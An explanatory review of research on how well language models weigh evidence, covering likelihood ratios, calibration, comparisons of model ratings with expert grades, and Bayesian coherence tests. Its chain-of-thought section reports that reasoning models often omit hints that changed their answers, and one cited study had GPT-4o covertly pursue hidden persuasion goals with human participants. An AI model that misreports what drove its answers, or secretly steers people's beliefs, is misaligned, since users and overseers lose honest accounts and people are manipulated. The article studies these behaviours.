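# How well language models judge the strength of evidence

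## What it means for evidence to be strong, and how a model's judgement of it is measured

People now use large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise clinical trials, compare conflicting reports and estimate how likely a scientific hypothesis is to hold up. A model that judges evidence well changes its conclusion by the right amount for each piece, a lot for a large controlled trial and very little for an anonymous post. Researchers have been testing whether models do this, and whether what a model writes about a piece of evidence matches the evidence's effect on its answers.

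*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) showed models a workplace message thread in which several sources disagreed about a customer retention rate. In one run, an analyst reported 49%, while the other sources pointed to about 82%. The analyst gave a 95% confidence interval (the margin for sampling error) of 48.97% to 49.03%, which is impossibly narrow. With the study's 2,400 observations, it should be about four percentage points wide. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given a similar report on its own and told to review the statistics, it wrote that the interval was 50 to 60 times too narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the whole thread, wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, but then settled on an estimate of 52 to 55%, which is 3 to 6 points from the analyst's figure and 27 to 30 points from that of the other sources.

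It looks like a mistake, but to tell whether it is one, and how large, we need to know how far the analyst's report should have moved the estimate.

### Strength as a likelihood ratio

Take a claim H and a piece of evidence E. The prior, P(H), is the probability that a person or a model gives to H before seeing E, and the posterior, P(H | E), is the probability afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation: 50% is odds of 1, 80% is odds of 4, and 10% is odds of 1/9. Bayes' rule then reads:

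posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The strength of the analyst's report depends on how much more often such a report would turn up if retention were near 49% than if it were near 82%, and has little to do with how rigorous the report looks. A careful survey of 2,400 customers would almost never find 49% if the truth were 82%, so its likelihood ratio would be very large. But an analyst could invent or garble figures whatever the true rate is, and that possibility pulls the ratio back towards 1. Pradhan and Goley similarly argue that a rational reader should give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics at all.

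Multiplying likelihood ratios gets clumsy when there are many pieces of evidence, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, and it equals the change in log-odds that the evidence should cause. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing used this quantity for codebreaking in 1940 and 1941, with Good as his main statistical assistant. Turing measured it in bans, using base-10 logarithms. A deciban (dB) is a tenth of a ban, so the weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can notice. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, he notes that likelihood ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13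 dB.

The same survey gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one third of the time. Each six is twice as probable from the loaded die and adds 3 dB. Any other throw is only four fifths as probable and subtracts 1 dB. Three sixes and five other throws therefore come to about 4 dB in favour of loading, a factor of roughly 2.6. The decibels can simply be added only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other under each hypothesis, so two news stories copied from one press release count as one piece of evidence.

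Here is what a likelihood ratio of 4, about 6 dB, does to different priors:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 4/99 | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 4/9 | 30.8% | 20.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 80% | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 396 | 99.7% | 0.7 |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, yet it moves a claim at even odds by 30 points and a one-in-a-hundred claim by about 3. A change in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of the strength of evidence. Good makes this objection with three shifts of the same size: from 0.5 to 0.75, from 0.75 to 1, and from 0.9 to 1.15. The first requires a factor of 3, the second requires an infinite factor, and the third is impossible.

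Strong evidence can also point the wrong way. Using a simple model with normally distributed weights of evidence, Turing and Good calculated that an investigation expected to yield 16 dB for the truth has a one-in-six chance of yielding less than 4 dB. It has about a 1-in-740 chance of favouring the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. A reader who follows such evidence to a wrong conclusion has not misjudged it, so a wrong answer alone is weak grounds for saying that a model weighed the evidence badly.

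"Weight" has a second meaning in this literature. John Maynard Keynes used it in 1921 for the total amount of evidence, favourable and unfavourable together. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the conclusion from forty tosses should be much harder to overturn. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word in roughly Keynes's sense when they measure how many new observations a belief is worth. Below, "weight of evidence" always means Good's logarithm.

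### Rating evidence, updating on it and being moved by it

The likelihood ratio determines how far evidence should move a belief. Researchers have to find out by experiment how far evidence actually moves a model's judgement, and their experiments measure at least three different things.

Rated strength is what a model writes when asked how strong or reliable a piece of evidence is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to grade the support behind clinical claims on four levels, from high to very low. The grades are for how well supported a claim is, not whether it is true. The claims include 395 medical practices that once seemed well supported but that randomised trials later overturned.

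A stated update is the change between the probabilities a model states before and after seeing the evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. They then revealed up to sixteen experimental results and collected a probability at each step. They report each update as the change in log-odds from one step to the next, in decibans (dB). A model that goes from 30% to 45% after reading a result has multiplied its odds by 1.9, so its stated update is 2.8 dB. These units allow comparison between models that started from different priors.

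Measured influence is the change in a model's answer, estimate or action when an experimenter adds, removes or alters the evidence and holds everything else fixed. Zhou, Sang and colleagues use a strict version of this in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026). They give a model a question and some outside information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. If the model gives that answer, they remove the information and ask four more times. They count the information as influential if the same answer comes back at most once, and as non-influential if it comes back three or four times. They don't score cases where it comes back twice.

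Influence in this sense differs from evidential support. A user's bare suggestion can be influential with no evidence behind it, and even an excellent proof counts as non-influential if the model would have given the same answer without it. The test also misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. Evidence that raises a model's confidence in an answer from 60% to 95% has a large weight, 11 dB, but no measured influence. If the answer is itself a probability, and the experimenter collects it in separate conversations with and without the evidence, the stated update equals the measured influence.

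The retention case shows how a model's rating of evidence can differ from the evidence's influence on its answer. Sonnet's remark that the interval looked suspicious can be read as a low rating, but its estimate of 52 to 55% suggests that the report had a large influence. A single run cannot establish this, because measuring influence requires knowing what the model would have answered without the report, or with a plausible interval in it. Pradhan and Goley therefore vary the analyst's message and leave the rest of the thread unchanged. Asking the model why it answered as it did cannot replace this comparison. *BeliefScope* (2026), whose experiments vary evidence and social pressure independently, notes that a model can justify its answer by the evidence even when something else helped to produce the shift.

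None of these measurements contains the likelihood ratio, so researchers need a separate standard to judge whether a model updated too much or too little. The studies differ most in where they get that standard. Some use experts' grades, and some use other probabilities given by the same model. Others use problems simple enough to have an exact answer, or check which claims later turn out to be true. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) uses a weaker standard based only on order. It tests whether a model is more confident after evidence from a controlled experiment than after a bystander's observation, but doesn't specify how much more confident the model should be.

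### Reading a probability off a model

Describing a language model as having a prior and a posterior implies that it has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Here, "belief" means only a measurable disposition to answer and act in certain ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some empirical support for this usage without taking a side in the philosophical debate. Smolin and Wilder gave each model sixteen questions and decisions about the same case, then tried to predict its responses from a single inferred number representing its degree of belief. For the best models, a probability obtained by asking once achieved over 90% of the inferred number's predictive performance. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a stated probability as a belief, neither of which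 requires it to be accurate: it should sum up what the model uses in deciding, and the model's choices should shift with it.

Researchers read the probability in three ways. The simplest is to ask the model to write it as text, which is called a verbalized probability. This works with any model, but the scale is coarse. Igoe and colleagues found fewer than a hundred distinct values among the 13,056 probabilities from each model that wrote its answer as text. The coarseness matters most near the ends of the scale. Going from 70% to 75% is a step of about 1 dB, but going from 95% to 99% is about 7 dB, and an answer of 100% corresponds to infinite log-odds. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also notes in its survey of earlier work that written confidence has a reputation for being too high.

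Another way is to read token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible continuation. If the question ends in "yes or no", the probability of "yes" can serve as the model's confidence. These probabilities are fine-grained, but they are unavailable for many closed models, and they depend on exactly what the next token is supposed to be. Li and colleagues gave small models information about a coin and compared the probability of "heads" as the next outcome with the model's estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, which should agree. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-outcome probability followed a written-out record of 64 tosses fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 would be perfect, but hardly responded to a rate stated in a sentence, with a slope of 0.01. When estimating the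 next hundred tosses, this model and two others of similar size followed the stated rate much more closely than the record.

The third method is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes back. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses ten samples per question, which is enough to tell firm answers from shaky ones but not enough to measure an update of ordinary size. With ten samples, a model whose true probability is 50% will often come out at 30% or 70%, while a 2 dB piece of evidence should move it only to 61%. Verbalized probabilities also vary from run to run. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder traced about half of the variation in stated probabilities for one case to the line of reasoning the model happened to write first.

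Researchers have not settled which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that favour each of the three, and finds that the verdict can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are the same. The choice of method can also decide a study's conclusion. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, misleading evidence about science questions, its written confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.875. This was the only combination of model and method they tested in which confidence responded as it should to evidence against a claim.

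Comparing a model's confidence before and after it sees evidence can also mislead if its answer has changed, because the two scores then refer to different claims. On grade-school mathematics problems in the same study, misleading evidence raised the written confidence of GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may well have been confident in a different answer each time. Measuring an update requires two probabilities for the same claim, which is why Igoe and colleagues keep the hypothesis fixed throughout.

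### Scoring the probabilities

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where, over a long run, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model can be perfectly calibrated without using any evidence. If half of a set of claims are true, it can do this by answering 50% to every one. Discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, is a separate skill.

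The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honest reporting of probabilities. If claims are true 80% of the time, stating 80% for each gives an average score of 0.16, while stating 95% gives 0.18 because the occasional confident miss adds a large error.

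A model's updates are calibrated if they meet the condition that Noé and colleagues set out for likelihood ratios. An update of 6 dB towards a claim, for example, should occur four times as often among true claims as among false ones. If it occurs only twice as often, the evidence was worth 3 dB and the model overreacted. If it occurs eight times as often, the model underreacted. Igoe and colleagues summarise this comparison as a single calibration slope. A good Brier score cannot replace this check, because the model's probabilities may already have been accurate before it was given any evidence.

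Coherence is agreement among a model's own probabilities under the rules of probability, whether or not they are accurate. Good recommended that human judges check for it by estimating the odds on all the evidence directly, estimating them again by multiplying the odds on part of the evidence by the factor for the rest, and seeing whether the two results agree. A model that puts a claim at 50%, judges the evidence four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and then answers 60% fails the check, because its own numbers imply 80%. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it is easy to run on almost any question, but it can't show which number is wrong. In this example, 60% may be a better forecast than 80% if the factor of 4 is wrong.

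## Asking models directly how strong evidence is

The easiest way to learn how a model judges a piece of evidence is to ask it for a rating, such as "low" or "four out of five". Checking whether the rating is right is harder. Researchers have compared models' ratings with the grades experts give the same evidence, and with the evidence's measured influence on the models' own answers.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it may identify the more reliable of two sources but still follow the less reliable one.

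### Grading a claim without its studies

Tayebi Arasteh's study, the largest to use outside grades, tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in June 2026. Twelve are general-purpose models such as Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, six have extra medical training, and four have extra training in step-by-step reasoning. All are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The study assembled 20,611 clinical claims with reference grades of high, moderate, low or very low. Each model received one claim at a time and had to choose a grade. A second version of the prompt added eight graded examples.

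The stated grades were no better than random guesses. The median model matched the reference grade on 22.2% of the test claims without examples and 21.8% with them, compared with 25% expected by chance. The models didn't get the order right either. The median rank correlation between the stated and reference grades was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

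Tayebi Arasteh then tested whether the grades could be read from the models' activations, the numbers that each layer produces as a model processes a claim. A linear readout multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for each grade. The study fitted these weights on 14,425 claims and tested them on 3,093 others. The median AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) across the 22 models was 71.8. The AUROC for the grade "low", for example, is the percentage of the time that a random claim graded "low" gets a higher score for "low" than a random claim with another grade. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. Each model's figure is an average over the four grades.

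Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express. The study's own controls count against interpreting this signal as knowledge of how good the evidence is. A classifier that only counts the words and letter sequences in each claim, without using a language model, reached an AUROC of 78.9. Adding the activations to it did not improve the predictions for any of the 22 models. The signal was also strongest in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is odd if it reflects expertise.

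The readout also failed to generalise to new material. When trained on two of the collection's three grading frameworks and tested on the third, it had an AUROC of 52.0, about chance level. On clinical topics missing from its training data, its median AUROC was 58.0. Individual topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh says the high values come from topics where recognising a claim's source is enough to grade it correctly.

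Two further tests give the signal little support. In six models, pushing the activations along the direction associated with the grade changed the models' stated certainty no more than pushing them in a random direction did. The study also reports that evidence strength and truth have separate directions in the activations, so neither helps predict the other. In the data for that test, however, almost all the weak claims came from one source and the strong ones from others, so the readout, which had an AUROC of 99.9 there, could have separated weak claims from strong ones by their source.

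The comparison between the readout and the stated grades is uneven, because the readout could learn from 14,425 graded claims which words go with which grade in this collection, while the models saw at most eight examples. Always answering "low" would beat the readout's median accuracy of 47.0%, since 48.5% of the test claims have that grade. In the version without examples, the study left out six models because they gave one grade to more than 80% of the claims or didn't follow the answer format. This rule would have excluded a model that answered "low" to every claim, even though its accuracy would have been more than twice the reported median for stated grades.

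Tayebi Arasteh proposes using the readout to flag weakly supported claims for review. The readout separates "low" and "very low" claims from the rest with a median AUROC of 69.2, but its median accuracy of 70.6% is below the 72.9% achieved by flagging every claim. A simple text classifier does about as well as the readout.

A more basic problem is that the models never saw the evidence. Of the claims, 19,870 (96%) report the finding of a single trial. Their grades are based on Trialstreamer, a database whose software estimates the probability that a trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh sorted the trials by this probability and labelled the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". Most trials score well, so one labelled "very low" may still be decent. One example claim, graded "very low", is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface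 roughness than glazed surfaces". It doesn't include the trial's size or how the trial assigned treatments. A human expert couldn't grade it either, and the study has no human results for comparison.

Expert panels at two US public health bodies supplied the grades for only 346 of the claims. The claims from the Preventive Services Task Force have a median length of nine words and name little more than a service and a population, as in "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy". A model can grade this claim if it remembers the research or the official recommendation. Recalling a verdict that others have reached is a useful skill, but it is closer to stating a prior than to weighing new evidence.

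The remaining 395 claims are about overturned medical practices, and the text given to the model reveals that they were overturned. The example that Tayebi Arasteh prints in full describes a trial in rural Sri Lanka in which lockable pesticide containers did not reduce self-poisoning, and it ends by describing the result as a reversal. The reference grade is still "high" because it records how well supported the practice seemed before the trial. A model that reads this text and answers "low" gets no credit, although "low" is a sensible grade for the evidence in favour of locked containers. Overturned practices make up 395 of the 513 claims graded "high".

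The chance-level result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can judge evidence. But someone who types a finding into a chatbot and asks how strong the evidence is makes nearly the same request that the study used, so the answer is unlikely to reflect the quality of the trial behind the finding.

### Grading whole papers

A model given the whole paper can at least look for the sample size, controls and statistics. Two studies gave models whole papers and got very different results.

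Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, tested two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025, on a task from clinical genetics. Doctors want to know whether a patient's rare genetic variant causes disease, and part of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on the variant's effects. Expert curators at ClinGen, a public resource for such judgements, record whether the experiments indicate damage and rate the evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. In the version of the criteria that Saadat and Fellay use, a rating of very strong requires an "OddsPath" calculation, a likelihood ratio for disease-causing against harmless variants.

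On the direction of the evidence, gpt-4o-mini had an accuracy of 0.93 and o4-mini 0.96. Answering "damage" every time would have scored about 0.90, because about nine in ten of the cases involved damage. The published rates imply that gpt-4o-mini recognised 13 of 35 cases without damage, and o4-mini 24 of 29.

gpt-4o-mini matched the curators' strength level in 36% of cases and o4-mini in 34%. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because Saadat and Fellay don't report how common each level is. They do report each model's accuracy within each level, averaged over the four levels. This was 26% for gpt-4o-mini and 28% for o4-mini, compared with the 25% that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

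Saadat and Fellay attribute the gap to where the information is found. A paper usually states that an altered protein lost most of its activity. Whether that counts as "moderate" or "strong" evidence depends on how well researchers have validated the laboratory test, for example on variants whose effects they already know, and on whether the test measures the function that matters in the disease. Those details are often in figures or supplements, or missing. Curators also grade the variant as a whole and can draw on several papers, while the models were given one paper at a time. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgement.

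*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports much closer agreement. The researchers gave four models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 24 papers on whether a virus resembling the mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. The models answered a long questionnaire about each paper's methods, statistics and limitations before rating the strength of its evidence from 1 to 5. Three experts rated each paper on the same scale. Most of the models' ratings matched the expert consensus or differed from it by one level.

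The researchers tested whether a model behaved like an additional expert by checking whether adding its rating of a paper to the experts' ratings increased the average distance between ratings. They report no significant differences for strength of evidence, but the p-value printed beside that statement, 0.0197, is below their own threshold of 0.05. GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts, giving mostly 1s and 2s, while the two larger Gemini models, Pro and Flash, were slightly more lenient, giving mostly 3s and above.

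The models were more lenient when they judged how many of ten criteria for a cancer-causing microbe a paper supported. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro credited it with supporting eight of the criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash credited it with supporting all ten.

Agreement within one level is a generous standard, because on a five-point scale a model that answered 3 for every paper would be within one level of every expert rating from 2 to 4. The distance measure also doesn't show whether a model ranks the stronger papers above the weaker ones. The researchers designed their own measures after Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, came out at only 0.34 for the experts' multiple-choice answers, even though at least two of the three experts had agreed on 92% of them. The experts' numerical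 ratings are an uncertain standard too, since on 19 of the 96, no two experts gave the same number.

The models were also poor at finding contradictions in full papers. A human reader had found 13. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of these, and the other two models found none. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results). Three of the models could therefore recognise most of the contradictions, but they rarely did so in a long document unless they were directed to the relevant passages. Similarly, in the retention case in the previous section, Claude Opus 4.5 caught the impossible interval when its task was to review that one report.

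| Study | What the model saw | Source of the reference grade | Models | Agreement on strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebi Arasteh | One claim, without its studies | Mostly software that scores a trial's risk of bias | 22 open-weight models | 22% exact, four levels |
| Saadat and Fellay | One whole paper | Curators' grade for the variant, which can rest on several papers | gpt-4o-mini, o4-mini | 34 to 36% exact, four levels |
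| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | One whole paper and a detailed questionnaire | Three experts who read the same paper | GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Mostly within one level, five levels |

These studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference matters most. Giving models the whole paper is clearly not enough, since the models in the genetics study had whole papers and still graded strength at close to chance. In the breast cancer study, the experts based their ratings on the same text the models read, the questions pointed to the relevant details, and the scoring was lenient about small errors. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than gpt-4o-mini. A recent model may be able to grade evidence roughly as experts do when the text contains everything the grade depends on, but the support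 for this is 24 papers about one virus.

Asking several models is a weaker safeguard than asking several experts. In the breast cancer study, the models agreed with each other more than the experts did, and Igoe and colleagues found that when models rank evidence differently from experts, they differ in the same way. A grade that four models agree on may therefore be little more reliable than a grade from one.

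### Reporting what counted in a decision

Expert grades can't show whether a rating describes the model's own behaviour. For that, researchers have to measure how much a factor affects the model's choices and ask the model about it separately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this for everyday choices such as which condo to buy. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, a set of artificial preferences by training them on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute x had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth chose the condo with the higher total:

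w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The training data contained 50 choices for each character but never the weights themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated from them how much weight it gave each attribute. They used separate conversations to ask the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, so that it couldn't infer its preferences from its earlier choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, without the new preferences, answered the same questions, their reports hardly correlated with these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

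Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation on record for people in this kind of task is about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated the actual weights by logistic regression, in which each attribute adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of choosing an option. Turing's weights of evidence add up in the same way. A model that can report how much ceiling height counted in its choice might also be able to report how many decibans it gave a clinical trial.

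That would require more than a good correlation, though. If a model reported every weight at half its true size, the correlation would be perfect, but every reported update would be half the real size. A correlation of 0.54 also leaves about 70% of the variation in the actual weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine their own workings at all, since the training that instilled the preferences may also have taught the models to describe those preferences correctly.

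Models that reason in writing before they answer (chain of thought) also give an unprompted account of what they are relying on. Researchers can check this account by planting a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In these runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged user suggestions 53.9% of the time and hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time. Young took the six kinds of hint from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

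The final answers that users see are even less complete than the thinking text. By a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Acknowledgement may also depend on the kind of influence. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

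All such rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On user suggestions, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 41,832 runs in Young's experiment work out to one per model, question and condition, so some of the answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. *Did the Model Use That?*, described in the previous section, instead repeats each question four times without the outside information.

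*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful when it omits a hint that affected the answer. Written reasoning is always selective, and the model may still correctly describe other considerations that affected its answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so a mention doesn't show that the hint was used.

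Even if a model always acknowledged the hints it used, that would not show how well it judges the strength of evidence, because an acknowledgement is only a yes or a no. Saying that the user suggested B would count the same whether the suggestion raised the model's probability for B from 45% to 55% (about 2 dB) or from 5% to 95% (about 26 dB).

### Forecasting a change of belief

Knowing in advance how much a piece of evidence would change a model's judgment would often help, for example when deciding whether a study is worth running. Researchers do not seem to have published a study in which a model forecasts such a change in its own judgment and the actual change is then measured. The closest work may be that of Binder and colleagues (2024), as Plunkett and colleagues describe it. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to a prompt, and each model predicted its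 own responses better than other models could. Plunkett and colleagues object that a model could do this by computing the response internally and reporting only the requested part, which would be a very limited kind of introspection. This limitation would hardly matter to someone who only wants an accurate forecast.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Suppose that in one conversation, a model puts a claim at 30% and predicts that a trial with a certain size and result would raise it to 60%. In another, it starts at 30%, reads the trial and goes to 40%. The predicted shift is 5.4 dB and the measured shift is 1.9 dB, so the trial moves the model about a third as far as predicted. The experiment would show whether to believe the model when it calls a piece of evidence decisive, but not which of the two shifts was justified.

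In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how far people would change their minds. They had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o and rate a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. In many conversations, GPT-4o had instructions to pursue a hidden goal, so the shifts reflect persuasion more than strength of evidence. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, predicted each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, with a typical error of 20 to 22 points. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average shift for everyone would have done about as well as the worst of the four models. People react very differently to the same argument, which limits how accurate any such prediction can be.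 A model's forecast of its own shift would be easier to test, because researchers can give the same model the same evidence repeatedly.

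## Updates checked against the model's own probabilities

If a trial moves a model from 30% to 40%, the stated update is 1.9 dB, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model moved by the right amount. The easiest standard to obtain is the model's own probabilities. Researchers ask the model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and separately for its posterior. They then check whether the posterior matches the one they calculate from the other three numbers with Bayes' rule.

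Suppose a model knows a patient's age and weight and puts the chance of diabetes at 30%. In separate conversations, it estimates that a high glucose reading would occur in 60% of such patients with diabetes and 20% of those without. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a high reading should raise the odds from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of 56%. When shown the high reading, the model instead answers 80%.

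Two measures of this mismatch are common. The first is the squared difference between 0.80 and 0.56, about 0.06, which is a Brier score with the computed posterior in place of the outcome. The second uses log-odds: the model updated by 9.7 dB, while its own likelihoods supported an update of 4.8 dB. The model may have overreacted to the evidence, or its likelihoods may be wrong, since 80% would be correct if high readings were in fact about nine times as common among patients with diabetes as among those without it.

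The test is also informative only if the model gives the evidence some chance of occurring under the alternative hypothesis. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) took experiments originally run on people and repeated them with GPT-4o and a Claude model. In one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model had given the evidence a probability of zero under the alternative. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 100% from any prior above zero, so a model can pass by answering 100%, which reveals almost nothing about how it combines a prior with evidence.

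### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) avoids round numbers by using token probabilities. It tests pre-trained models, which predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. In one example, the text is about literature and a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers."

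The model assigns a probability to each author's name before the evidence (the prior) and after it (the posterior). To get the likelihoods, Imran and colleagues reversed the order, putting "My favourite author is Jane Austen" first and reading off the probability of the sentence about social observers. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they computed:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

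observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The expected update is the weight of evidence calculated from the model's own likelihoods, and the observed update is the change in its log-odds. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two, measured here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation. GPT-4o generated the material, which covered ten categories.

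All the models had a positive BCC, and larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. Imran and colleagues give these figures for a smaller and a larger model in each family:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
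| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

The BCC is a correlation, so it does not measure the size of updates. It would be 1 even if every observed update were ten times the expected one. The gradient, the slope of observed against expected updates, does measure size and should be 1, but in these models it is below 0.5. At gradients of 0.30 to 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 2 to 3.

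Some of this shortfall comes from scatter, which flattens the gradient. Dividing each gradient by its BCC removes that effect and gives the ratio of the spread of the observed updates to that of the expected ones. This ratio is between 0.50 and 0.74 for all ten models, and the larger model has the higher ratio in only three of the five families. So the models underreact to evidence, judged by their own likelihoods, and larger models mainly do better at getting the relative sizes of updates right.

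Imran and colleagues don't know why the models underreact, but they suspect it is connected to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the short names. A mismatch in this test may also reflect how people write as well as how the model weighs evidence. The prior and posterior come from one order of sentences and the likelihoods from the other. People may phrase things differently depending on what they said first, so a model that predicts text well need not treat the two orders alike.

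The choice of measure may also explain why these results conflict with those of Fluri and colleagues (2023), who found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found no gain because its measure was based on the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions. The BCC trend may not hold for current assistants, since Imran and colleagues tested only models of up to 15 billion parameters and left out those with instruction training.

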